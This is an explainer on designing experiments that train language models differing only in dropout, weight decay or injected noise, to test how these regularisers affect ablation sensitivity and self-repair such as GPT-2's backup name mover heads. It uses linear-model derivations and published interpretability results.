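# Training matched models to test whether dropout, weight decay and noise change sensitivity to ablation

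## Background: regularisers, ablation and the suspicion about dropout

Ablation is a standard way of finding out what a part of a trained neural network does. A researcher picks a component (a single unit, an attention head or a whole layer), replaces its output with something uninformative, and measures how much the network's output or loss changes. The size of this change is the component's ablation sensitivity. A large change means that the network relied on the component. A small change can mean that the component did little, or that the rest of the network behaved differently during the ablated run and compensated for the missing component. Researchers call this self-repair or compensation, and it makes it harder to use ablation to work out how a network does something.

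Researchers still don't know why networks compensate for ablation. An early suspicion was that the cause is the regulariser, which is anything added to training to constrain what the network learns. Dropout, one of the most common regularisers, switches off parts of the network at random during training, which might lead the network to develop redundant parts. The direct way to test this is to train matched models that differ only in the regulariser, then ablate them all in the same way.

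### Dropout, weight decay and injected noise

On each training step, dropout multiplies the output h of every unit it covers by a fresh random mask m:

h′ = m · h / (1 − p), where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

The dropout rate p is the probability that a unit is set to zero on a given training step. Dividing the remaining activations by 1 − p keeps the average of h′ equal to h, so later layers receive inputs of the usual size. After training, the mask is no longer applied and the network uses every unit.

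Weight decay acts on the network's weights and leaves its activity alone. Each step pulls every weight w a little towards zero, on top of the ordinary learning update:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss, and λ sets the strength of the decay. If a weight's gradient is zero, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, ten thousand steps reduce it to about 55% of its starting value. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss. The two differ with Adam, the optimiser used for most language models. The usual variant, AdamW, replaces η · ∇L(w) with Adam's rescaled step and keeps the decay term as written.

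Noise injection adds random numbers to the network's internal values during training:

h′ = h + σ · ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise

Dropout is a kind of noise that multiplies each unit's activation by m / (1 − p), a random factor with mean 1 and variance p / (1 − p), about 0.11 at p = 0.1. It therefore disturbs a strongly active unit more than a quiet one, while the additive noise above disturbs both equally. Dropout also sometimes removes a unit's signal entirely, which modest Gaussian noise does not do. A network trained with weight decay alone uses all its units on every training step, so there is much less obvious reason to suspect that weight decay changes sensitivity to ablation.

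### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Write a(x) for the output of a component on an input x. Researchers replace it in three common ways and let the rest of the network run as usual:

- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of a(x).
- Mean ablation puts in the average of a over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in a(x′), the component's output on a different input x′, and usually averages the result over several choices of x′.

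Zero ablation of a unit is almost exactly what dropout does during training, but without the rescaling. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies across the reference set.

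Mean ablation depends a good deal on the choice of reference set. Wang and colleagues studied a task using sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. Averaging over those same sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which helps to solve the task. So they averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. Resample ablation instead inserts a value that the network really produces, but it is noisier, since any single x′ may push the output in some direction of its own.

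### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case of compensation comes from that study. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The model converts the final sum into logits, which are scores for every possible next token. "Head 9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

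The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

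Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, and others use that signal to steer the last stage away from John. The last stage consists of three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to "Mary" (average attention weight 0.59) and copy it to the output. When they simulated each of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

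Removing all three ought to have wrecked the behaviour. The logit difference fell by about 5%.

Wang and colleagues then looked for heads whose direct effect had changed. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output itself, leaving out its influence on later components. Several heads that had contributed little before the removal were now the main contributors, and they named eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads. A backup component matters little in the intact model but matters a lot once another component is removed.

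Of the eight heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one leans towards the wrong name, and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The cut-off that produced the number eight (an effect above 2%) was arbitrary, by the paper's own account. Part of the rescue came from two "negative" name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which ordinarily push the right name down. After the removal they pushed it down less, and 10.7 even began to push it up.

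Heads in the same layer read the same input and run in parallel, so a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9 with two of the name movers, and the third name mover is in a later layer. Removing the name movers therefore cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. It can only change how much their output affects the logits, through the final normalisation step. Any help from 9.0 is thus mostly static redundancy, meaning that several components carry the same signal whether or not anything is ablated. Compensation, strictly speaking, is a change in the rest of the network during the ablated run that offsets the lost direct effect. Both make an ablation look harmless, and a regulariser could plausibly affect one without the other.

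Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and got a larger fall, of 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57 (about 11%). The two protocols differ in more than one way.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | mean over three-name sentences, within each template | zero |
| Sentences | 15 templates, with the names in either order | one main template, 96 prompts for each of four random seeds |
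| Intact logit difference | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Fall after removing the three heads | about 5% (roughly 0.18) | 0.28 (about 11%) |

Zero ablation may explain part of the gap, because it also deletes the constant part of each head's output. But the intact scores already differ by a full logit, so the choice of sentences must matter too, and these two results are not enough to separate the causes. Each number is valid for its own protocol, but the two are not comparable because they measure different things. Comparing two models requires using the same protocol for both.

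Gong and colleagues did add good evidence of real compensation. After they removed the name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight backups to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their intact-model outputs, so that the backups could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

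Normalisation explains only a little of this. Deleting a head changes the scale by which the model divides its residual stream, and Rushing and Nanda had identified that rescaling as one source of self-repair. When the scale was held at its values from the intact model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The backups' response was also specific to the removal of the name movers. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth, and removing those did not affect the backups in particular.

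### The suspicion, and how it would have to work

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that dropout during training had caused the compensation, so that "the model was optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They did not test this but asked for more work on it, and in an appendix they called both the reason and the mechanism unclear.

The idea caught on anyway. Commenters raised the same question under the post for *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video in which Nanda goes through the paper with three of its authors. Aryaman Arora wrote that he would think dropout is responsible for backup heads existing and taking over. Another commenter agreed that this was the intuitive answer but noted a report of backup heads in a model that had no dropout.

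The suspicion only makes sense if GPT-2 was trained with dropout. A configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for a model built on GPT-2, sets dropout to 0.1 in three places: on the attention weights, on the embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input tokens) and on what each layer adds to the residual stream. These library settings apply when someone trains the model further. They are decent but indirect evidence of what OpenAI used in the original training run.

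None of these three kinds of dropout removes a whole attention head. Dropout on the residual stream zeroes scattered coordinates of a layer's summed output, and it practically never zeroes all 768 at one position. Attention dropout comes closer, because a name mover relies largely on one attention weight, the one that links the end of the sentence to "Mary". At p = 0.1, each head loses that link on one training step in ten. If the three heads lose it independently, at least one of them loses it 27% of the time, which would steadily favour having several name movers and later heads that step in when an earlier one fails. But all three lose the link together, which is the situation the ablation creates, only once in a thousand times. Dropout could therefore plausibly lead to backup heads, but much less directly than "the model trained with its heads missing" suggests.

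### Compensation in models without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, provide the strongest evidence against the suspicion. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They report that it was trained without any form of dropout, including stochastic depth and layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random. The absence of these two methods is important because the study ablated whole layers.

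Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each of 1,209 prompts, they measured every layer's importance by its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and by its total effect. The total effect was how far that logit moved when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let everything downstream respond. They used 15 replacement prompts each time, because single replacements gave very noisy results.

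A layer's total effect should be at least as large as its direct effect, since removing the layer also deprives later layers of input. For most prompts and layers the reverse held. To see why, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later layer with and without the ablation, and added up the differences:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect in the ablated run − direct effect in the intact run)

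In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with attention), which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. In the middle layers of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers' weaker suppression, so a good share of the "self-repair" here involves no backup component.

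The other piece of evidence is much slighter. In the comments under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, one participant described an informal test on GPT-Neo 125M, a model from the research group EleutherAI that is about the size of GPT-2 small. The input was ten random tokens followed by the same ten again, so a model that detects the repetition can predict the second half. Four heads in layer 6 attend in the pattern this requires. Ablating head 6.1 raised the loss, while ablating 6.0, 6.6 or 6.11 lowered it slightly. But after 6.1 was ablated, ablating the other three raised the loss. The commenter's "current impression" was that compensation still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

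All four heads are in the same layer, so ablating head 6.1 cannot have changed the other three. Any compensation must have come from how later layers used the three remaining heads, as the commenter also guessed. The "lesser extent" is very weak evidence because it is not backed by a number or by a run of the same test on GPT-2.

GPT-Neo's settings support the view that it was trained without dropout. A configuration file for a model derived from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 125M sets attention, embedding and residual dropout to 0, and the library documentation, Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo*, gives 0.0 as the default for residual dropout. The file also has one value of 0.1, but it applies to an optional summary layer for classification that isn't used to predict text. A training configuration for a related small model, Hugging Face's *gpt3 PAR small 256*, sets every dropout rate to 0 and weight decay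 to 0.10. If the released model was trained in a similar way, it was still regularised by weight decay despite having no dropout.

### What existing models cannot settle

McGrath and colleagues wrote that their result disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does disprove the strong version, that networks compensate for ablation only because of dropout, since their Chinchilla-like model clearly compensates and was trained without dropout. But the original hypothesis was about GPT-2, and dropout could still have produced or strengthened GPT-2's backup heads, even if other networks develop something similar without it.

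Let C(p, z) be the amount of compensation in a model with dropout rate p, where z stands for everything else about the model, including its data, architecture, size and the rest of its training. Compensation is C(0.1, z₁) in GPT-2 small and C(0, z₂) in the Chinchilla-like model. The second value is above zero, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. The contribution of dropout is C(0.1, z) − C(0, z), which can't be calculated from the existing models discussed here because no two of them have the same z and differ only in dropout rate.

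The differences in z are large. The Chinchilla-like model has more than fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The studies also used different interventions and measurements. One removed three heads and reported the fall in the logit difference between two names, while the other removed whole layers and reported the share of a single logit that was restored.

GPT-Neo seems a better match for GPT-2 small, since both have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. But half of GPT-Neo's layers attend only to nearby text, it takes inputs twice as long, and it was trained on different documents. Participants in the same comment thread also found that its token embeddings all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 against 0.225 for GPT-2 small, because they share a large constant vector. They reported that the logit lens, which reads predictions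 from intermediate layers, works on GPT-2 but fails on the small GPT-Neo. If the two models do differ in how much they compensate, dropout is only one of many possible explanations.

Compensation may also have causes that don't depend on dropout. McGrath and colleagues offered the conjecture of a "natural dropout", in which gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component during training and so favours networks that still work without it. Wang and colleagues pointed out that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different uses across the full training text can easily look redundant on one narrow task. If either account is right, a network trained without dropout would still compensate to some degree, and dropout might increase that compensation, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Dropout could reduce compensation by spreading a signal evenly over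 many components from the start, so that losing any one of them leaves little to make up.

Finding out which of these happens requires models pretrained with and without dropout, with z held fixed. Each training condition, together with all of its random seeds, forms one arm of the experiment. For example, one arm might train at p = 0.1 and another at p = 0, on the same data and with the same architecture. A researcher would then ablate comparable components in both arms and measure how much less damage this does in the dropout arm, and how much of the difference comes from compensation and how much from static redundancy.

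## What each regulariser should do, worked out in a linear model

A linear model with a few units is enough to work out how each regulariser should affect ablation sensitivity. It is best to do this before training any models, because afterwards it is easy to invent an explanation for why dropout lowered sensitivity, raised it, or left it unchanged.

Suppose k units all carry the same signal s, whose mean square is 1. A read-out takes a weighted sum of the units, with weights w₁ to w_k, and its target is s. Without a regulariser, any weights that sum to 1 give zero error, so the network may use all the units equally or rely on only one.

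### Dropout and the even split

During training with dropout, the read-out computes

ŷ = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ/(1 − p) · s

where Σ means the sum over the k units. The masks are independent and each random factor has variance p/(1 − p), so the average squared error is the error of the average output plus the variance that the masks add:

average error = (1 − W)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ², where W = Σ wᵢ

The second term is the dropout penalty. For a given total W, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, so an even split is best. Putting wᵢ = W/k into the formula and minimising over W gives

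W = k / (k + p/(1 − p))

With k = 4 and p = 0.1, the weights are about 0.243 each and sum to about 0.973. Removing one unit lowers the output by about 0.24, when the target output is 1. A network that puts all its weight on one unit loses its entire output if that unit is removed, and nothing if any other unit is. Under dropout, the best such network has an average error of 0.100, compared with 0.027 for the even split.

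Removing a randomly chosen unit lowers the output by nearly the same average amount in both networks, 0.25 when one unit carries everything and 0.243 with the even split. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two networks as its best and worst cases. If each of n units fails with a small probability p, the average loss of output is p in both, but the variance of the loss is about p/n for the even split and p for the concentrated network. An experiment that reports only the average fall across units could therefore miss the effect. The squared error does show it, averaging 0.25 in the concentrated network and 0.073 in the even one after one random removal.

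Without dropout, how the output is divided among units depends on the starting weights. If only the read-out learns, every weight receives the same gradient, so the initial differences between weights stay the same. If each unit also learns how strongly to pick up the signal, small initial advantages grow. For small starting weights, each unit's final share of the output is proportional to the square of the sum of its two initial weights. Four units with initial sums of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 end up with about 3%, 13%, 30% and 53% of the output. The arm without dropout should therefore divide the output unevenly, but not so unevenly that one unit produces all of it.

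The derivation assumes that the copies already exist. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2018) argue in *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise* that dropout-like noise also encourages copies to form. A unit cannot improve its own signal-to-noise ratio, because the noise grows with the signal, but summing correlated units improves the ratio because their signals add up while their independent noises partly cancel. In the example above, the ratio is 9 for one unit and 36 for the sum of four equal units.

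Their measurements show only a small effect. In a 16-layer image network, multiplicative noise raised the correlation between features slightly, and in LSTMs (an older kind of language model) the average correlation stayed below 0.1 even with dropout. The image models were also not all matched, since for CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets, the noisy model had ten times the weight decay of the model without noise.

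Language models also minimise log loss rather than squared error, which changes the shape of the penalty. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that with log loss the penalty stays bounded even as a single weight goes to infinity. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, using units that always point to the right one. If it relies on one unit, dropout at p = 0.1 reduces its output to chance a tenth of the time, so the average loss cannot fall below 0.1 · ln 2, or about 0.07. With four units, each strong enough to settle the answer alone, the floor is 0.1⁴ · ln 2, or about 0.00007. Spreading the weight over several units still lowers the loss, but the split no longer has to be even. Removing one of four equal units would cut the logit by a quarter but hardly change the loss, so both are worth recording.

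### Weight decay on one layer or on both

If weight decay covers only the read-out, it adds (λ/2) · Σ wᵢ² to the error. This is the dropout penalty with a different constant, so it also favours an even split. At λ = 0.22 it gives exactly the same weights as dropout at p = 0.1. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) showed in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that, in linear regression with fixed inputs, additive noise reduces to this kind of penalty, the ridge regression penalty, and so does dropout once each input is rescaled to a standard size. The even split is part of what statisticians call a "grouping effect", which Zou and Hastie (2005) describe in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* as strongly correlated predictors tending to enter or leave a model together.

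But real networks also train the units, and weight decay normally covers those weights too. Let vᵢ be the weight with which unit i picks up the signal, so that its contribution to the output is cᵢ = wᵢ · vᵢ. The cheapest way to make a given contribution is to give both weights the same size, and then

(λ/2) · (wᵢ² + vᵢ²) = λ · |cᵢ|

The total penalty is λ · Σ |cᵢ|, which depends only on the sum of the contributions when they all have the same sign. One unit with both weights equal to 1 has a penalty of λ, and so do four units with all their weights equal to 0.5. Weight decay on both layers therefore does not determine how the total is split among identical units.

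Parhi and Nowak (2023) explain in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* that the same balancing holds for ReLU units, and for any others whose output doubles when their input doubles, if the biases are not decayed. The resulting penalty resembles the lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so training tends to leave many units unused. If the units are not perfect copies, weight decay might therefore make the network rely on fewer of them and raise its sensitivity to ablation.

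Training both layers does not change the result for dropout. In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) found that the penalty in linear networks with one hidden layer is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the units' squared contributions. A unit's contribution is the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. They proved that every unit contributes equally at the best solution. In simulations with 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between units' contributions shrank towards zero, and shrank faster at higher dropout rates. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deep linear networks.

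Units can contribute equally without being redundant. If two units carry two independent signals of equal size, removing either unit destroys half the information. Dropout can make a network redundant only where it has more units than signals. Mianjy and colleagues' analysis suggests that dropout helps create this surplus, because it also favours solutions that discard the weakest signals.

### The 2026 result on identical heads

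Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, offer a proposition that seems to contradict the finding that weight decay is indifferent. It concerns the query matrices of two attention heads, which determine what each head looks for. If A and B are the two matrices and their sum is fixed, then

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = ½‖A + B‖² + ½‖A − B‖²

The first term on the right cannot change, so weight decay can only shrink the second, and the penalty is lowest when the two heads have identical query matrices.

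This is the read-out result with matrices in place of single weights, and it depends just as heavily on holding the total fixed. Nothing in a transformer fixes that total, because the network never adds two heads' query matrices together. Each head's query matrix works with its own key matrix and feeds its own softmax (the step that turns scores into attention weights). Weight decay also shrinks the key matrices, so the two-layer case is a closer guide, and decaying both matrices tends to make their product low-rank. Xiao and colleagues call the proposition a "toy-model insight" and leave open how far the mechanism operates in full attention.

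They also measured how much the query matrices of different heads overlap, on a scale where 1 means that all heads read from the same subspace. The average is 0.188 for GPT-2 small and 0.100 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.083 and 0.031 for random matrices. Training produces some overlap, but there is no reason to attribute it to weight decay without a matched model trained with none. Heads that read from similar subspaces may still write quite different things.

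### Why a network can outgrow additive noise

Now add noise of size σ to each unit's activation and remove the other regularisers. The average error becomes

(1 − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + σ² · Σ wᵢ²

If the activations are fixed, the penalty again favours an even split. If they can grow, the network can multiply every vᵢ by 10 and divide every wᵢ by 10, which leaves the signal reaching the output unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. As the activations grow further, the penalty approaches zero, and so does the pressure to spread the signal. This rescaling doesn't reduce dropout's penalty, because dropout noise grows with the activation. Its penalty depends on the products wᵢvᵢ, which stay the same.

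Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, saw this escape when they trained small image classifiers with additive noise in one layer at a time. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, weights that were free to grow ended up 13 to 51 times as large as weights confined between −1 and 1. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was 0.6 to 1.7. Normalisation after the noisy layer probably makes the growth harmless to later layers.

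They also found that nonlinear networks could avoid the effects of Gaussian noise that multiplies the activations. Some layers learned to produce values that were either near zero or large, so the rest of the network only had to distinguish the two. This should not work against dropout, because dropout can set a large value to exactly zero.

Weight decay does not restore the pressure towards an even split, even though it limits how far the activations can grow. With noise and decay on both layers, the smallest penalty for a contribution cᵢ is 2 · √((σ² + λ/2) · λ/2) · |cᵢ|, which is again proportional to |cᵢ|. The table gives the penalty for a total contribution of exactly 1, with p = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and σ = 1/3.

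| Regulariser | Everything on one unit | Even split over four |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Weight decay, read-out only | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Weight decay, both layers | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Additive noise, fixed activations | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Additive noise, activations free to grow | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
| Additive noise and weight decay on both layers | 0.180 | 0.180 |

Developers usually train language models with weight decay on most of their weights. In that setting, the linear model predicts that adding dropout spreads the signal but adding Gaussian noise does not.

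### Static redundancy without compensation

These predictions all concern static redundancy. In the even network with four units, removing one unit does not change the outputs or weights of the other three. The lost direct effect is 0.243 and the output falls by 0.243, so compensation is zero. It is also zero in the network that relies on a single unit. Dropout can therefore cut the worst-case damage to about a quarter without producing any self-repair.

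A small change to the read-out does produce some compensation for a removed unit. Suppose the read-out divides the sum of the unit outputs by the square root of the sum of their squares, much as a transformer normalises its residual stream. Four units that each output 1 give 4/√4 = 2. Removing one gives 3/√3, or about 1.73, so the output falls by 13% instead of the 25% it would fall without normalisation. The three remaining units still output 1, but the divisor is smaller, so the direct effect of each rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Together, these increases offset 46% of the removed unit's direct effect.

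This compensation comes from the architecture, so it should appear in every arm. It is weaker when the divisor includes a lot of other activity. If the rest of the stream has three times the summed squares of these four units, the output falls by 22.5%, close to the 25% fall without compensation.

Spreading the signal can even reduce this kind of compensation. If the units contribute 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and nothing else enters the divisor, removing the largest shrinks the divisor so much that the output rises by 25%. An arm with dropout could therefore be less sensitive to ablation and yet show less self-repair.

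A theory of spreading therefore does not predict self-repair by itself, because self-repair requires a backup component to respond when an earlier one is removed. Dropout can also favour this response, as a model with two units shows. The first unit outputs a · s. The second, in a later layer, outputs b · s minus g times the first unit's masked output. The network's output is the sum of the two units' masked outputs.

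At p = 0.1, the lowest average error comes from a = b = g = 0.9. The first unit then delivers the full signal and the second outputs nothing, unless the mask zeroes the first unit, in which case the second supplies the signal. The network fails only when both masks are zero, so its average error is 0.01, compared with 0.053 for the best even split between two units that do not affect each other. Without dropout, the backup has no advantage, because every combination that delivers the full signal is equally good.

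After training, with the masks off, the first unit contributes 0.90 and the second 0.09. Removing the first unit raises the second's contribution to 0.90, so the output falls by only 0.09 and compensation restores 90% of the lost direct effect.

| Network trained at p = 0.1 | Direct effect of the removed unit | Fall in output | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four parallel units, even split | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
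| First unit with a later backup | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Dropout gives both networks their low sensitivity to ablation, but only the second repairs itself. The backup works because the later unit can detect that the earlier one is missing. GPT-2's layers could in principle do the same, since dropout on the residual stream acts on a layer's output before later layers read it. But this dropout does not remove whole heads, so the signal that something is missing would be much weaker than in the linear model.

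## Training models that differ only in the regulariser

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained sets of language models that differed in their dropout. They used BERT-base, which predicts missing words, and the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of GPT-like models from EleutherAI. They trained models at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and also tried applying dropout only for the first 35% of training. Each run passed over its training text once. They mainly wanted to find out whether dropout is worth using in pretraining, but an experiment on ablation sensitivity needs the same kind of models and involves the same choices.

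### What to hold fixed

Matched models share their architecture, training text, optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Runs with the same regulariser setting form an arm and differ in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Reusing seeds across arms is the simplest way to keep the arms comparable. For example, the third run with dropout probability p = 0.1 then starts from the same weights as the third run with p = 0 and trains on the same batches in the same order.

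Turning on dropout can change the data order without anyone noticing if the training program draws the initial weights, the data order and the dropout masks from one stream of random numbers, because drawing the masks shifts the later draws. Using a separate random generator for each purpose prevents this.

The way the software packs text into sequences can also make the arms differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Its training software shuffles documents before joining them into fixed-length sequences, so each new seed changed the sequences as well as their order. Packing the text once and giving every arm the same file avoids this problem. Two of the ten 410M runs also had sudden spikes in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy, although they differed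 from the other eight only in seed, so one run per arm is not enough.

Two runs with the same seed can still produce very different models. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image networks on identical batches. When they changed a single weight in one network at the start, the two networks reached different solutions. Dropout is a far larger disturbance, since it alters activations throughout the network from the first step. Sharing seeds stops one arm from getting more favourable data or initial weights than another, but the paired models may be hardly more alike than two models with different seeds.

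The learning rate is a harder choice, but it is cleaner to fix it across the arms, then repeat the two main arms at a second value to see whether the result still holds. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, distinguishes "scientific" settings, whose effect the experiment measures, from "nuisance" settings, which the researcher should tune separately for each condition. It counts the learning rate as a nuisance setting because the best value tends to shift when other settings change. That suits a test of whether dropout can improve a model, but in an ablation experiment, retuning could make the arms differ in learning rate as well as regulariser, and the learning rate may itself affect redundancy.

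### Where the regulariser acts

A dropout rate means little unless the researcher also states where the masks act. The table lists the main places in a transformer.

| Where dropout acts | What a single zero in the mask removes | Most similar ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | one head's link between two positions | cutting that link |
| Residual stream | one coordinate of a layer's output at one position | none in common use |
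| Hidden units of an MLP | one unit at one position | zero ablation of the unit |
| Whole heads | a head's entire output | zero ablation of the head |
| Whole layers | a layer's entire output | zero ablation of the layer |

*Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes a form of dropout that removes whole attention heads, which GPT-2's dropout does not do. At each training step, the method draws one random bit per head in a layer, multiplies each head's output by its bit, and rescales the result to its usual size. With 12 heads and a drop probability of p = 0.1, a given layer is missing at least one head 72% of the time. According to *UniDrop* (2021), the aim was to stop a few heads from dominating the layer.

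*STLM Engineering Report* (2024) describes small language models with dropout on the embeddings and on the output of each attention layer. Moving the dropout elsewhere made little difference to its effects on the loss. Placement could still matter a great deal for ablation, because two placements that raise the loss equally might protect the network against different ablations. In the linear model, dropout spreads a signal over the components that the masks remove independently, so it encourages redundancy among units if the masks remove units, or among heads if they remove heads.

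Two kinds of dropout arm are therefore worth training. One should apply dropout in the same places as GPT-2, since the original suspicion was about GPT-2. The other should drop whole heads, as a positive control. If training with heads missing does not make a model less sensitive to losing heads, the measurement is probably flawed, and a null result in the GPT-2-style arm would be very weak evidence that GPT-2's dropout has no effect on sensitivity.

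### How many strengths to train

Adding a third arm with a different dropout rate lets us check whether the difference in sensitivity to ablation grows with the rate. Such a trend is harder to explain as chance or as a bug in one arm than a difference between two arms.

The dropout rates that Liu and colleagues used are further apart in noise variance than in p. The variance is 0.43 at p = 0.3, almost four times its value at p = 0.1. Rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give variances of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.25, roughly doubling each time.

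Low dropout rates are probably more informative than very high ones. In the linear model, the even split is the best solution at any rate above zero, and a higher rate mainly makes the network reach it faster. If real networks behave like this, a long run at p = 0.05 could produce most of the effect, and an experiment with only 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would miss the rates where the effect grows fastest. Low rates should also raise the loss less, which makes the arms easier to compare.

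If additive noise has a fixed σ, a network can reduce the noise's relative effect during training by enlarging its activations. Setting σ to a fixed fraction of the layer's current typical activation size removes this benefit.

### What dropout did to the models, and to editing them

Liu and colleagues found that models trained without dropout did better than models trained with it at language modelling, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones (the BLiMP benchmark), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). This is not very surprising, since dropout mainly helps by reducing overfitting, and a model trained for a single pass over its text has little opportunity to overfit.

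Applying dropout only early in training was also worse than leaving it out. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), which proposed this schedule, reported that it lowered final training loss and improved accuracy, but in image models.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily two methods could edit the models. MEND takes the gradient for a single correction, such as a new answer to a factual question, and uses a small helper network to turn it into a change to the weights of a few layers. ReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns a small adjustment to the hidden representations that pass between layers. MEND worked better on models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked about equally well with or without it.

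They took this as a sign that dropout leads a model to store several copies of the same information. MEND changes only some of the weights, so any copies elsewhere keep supporting the old answer. If four equal copies contribute to a logit and the edit reaches one of them, three quarters of the old contribution remains. ReFT can act on the representation after the copies' outputs have been added together, so it does not have to reach each copy separately. Multiple copies would explain why there was a gap with MEND but not with ReFT.

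The interpretation is plausible, but editability is only indirect evidence of redundancy. MEND might do worse because dropout changes the gradients that the helper network uses, or because the dropout models were weaker to begin with.

There is also good evidence that successful edits reveal little about where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple editing method, editing the heads whose activity best predicted truthfulness worked far better than editing random heads. With an optimised method, random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these each achieved the full effect. ReFT also optimises its edits, so its equal success in both arms may reveal little about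 the number of copies.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit does not show that the edited location was necessary, or even the best one to edit. Ablation tests redundancy more directly, because it involves no separate optimisation that might succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

### Equal steps, equal loss or equal accuracy

The main confound in a dropout experiment is the difference in loss. After the same number of steps, models trained with dropout are weaker than models trained without it, although the reverse can happen if the training text repeats many times, because dropout then prevents overfitting. Weaker models may respond differently to ablation whatever made them weak. For example, they may have fewer specialised heads or less performance to lose.

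| Match on | What is equal | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | text, number of updates, schedule | loss and skill at the task |
| Held-out loss | average quality of prediction | number of updates, stage of the schedule, skill at particular tasks |
| Task accuracy | share of right answers | confidence, which answers are right, general skill, number of updates |

Comparing models after the same number of training steps measures the whole effect of dropout, including any part that comes from slower learning. Matching on loss is meant to remove that part by comparing the final dropout model with an earlier checkpoint of the model without dropout.

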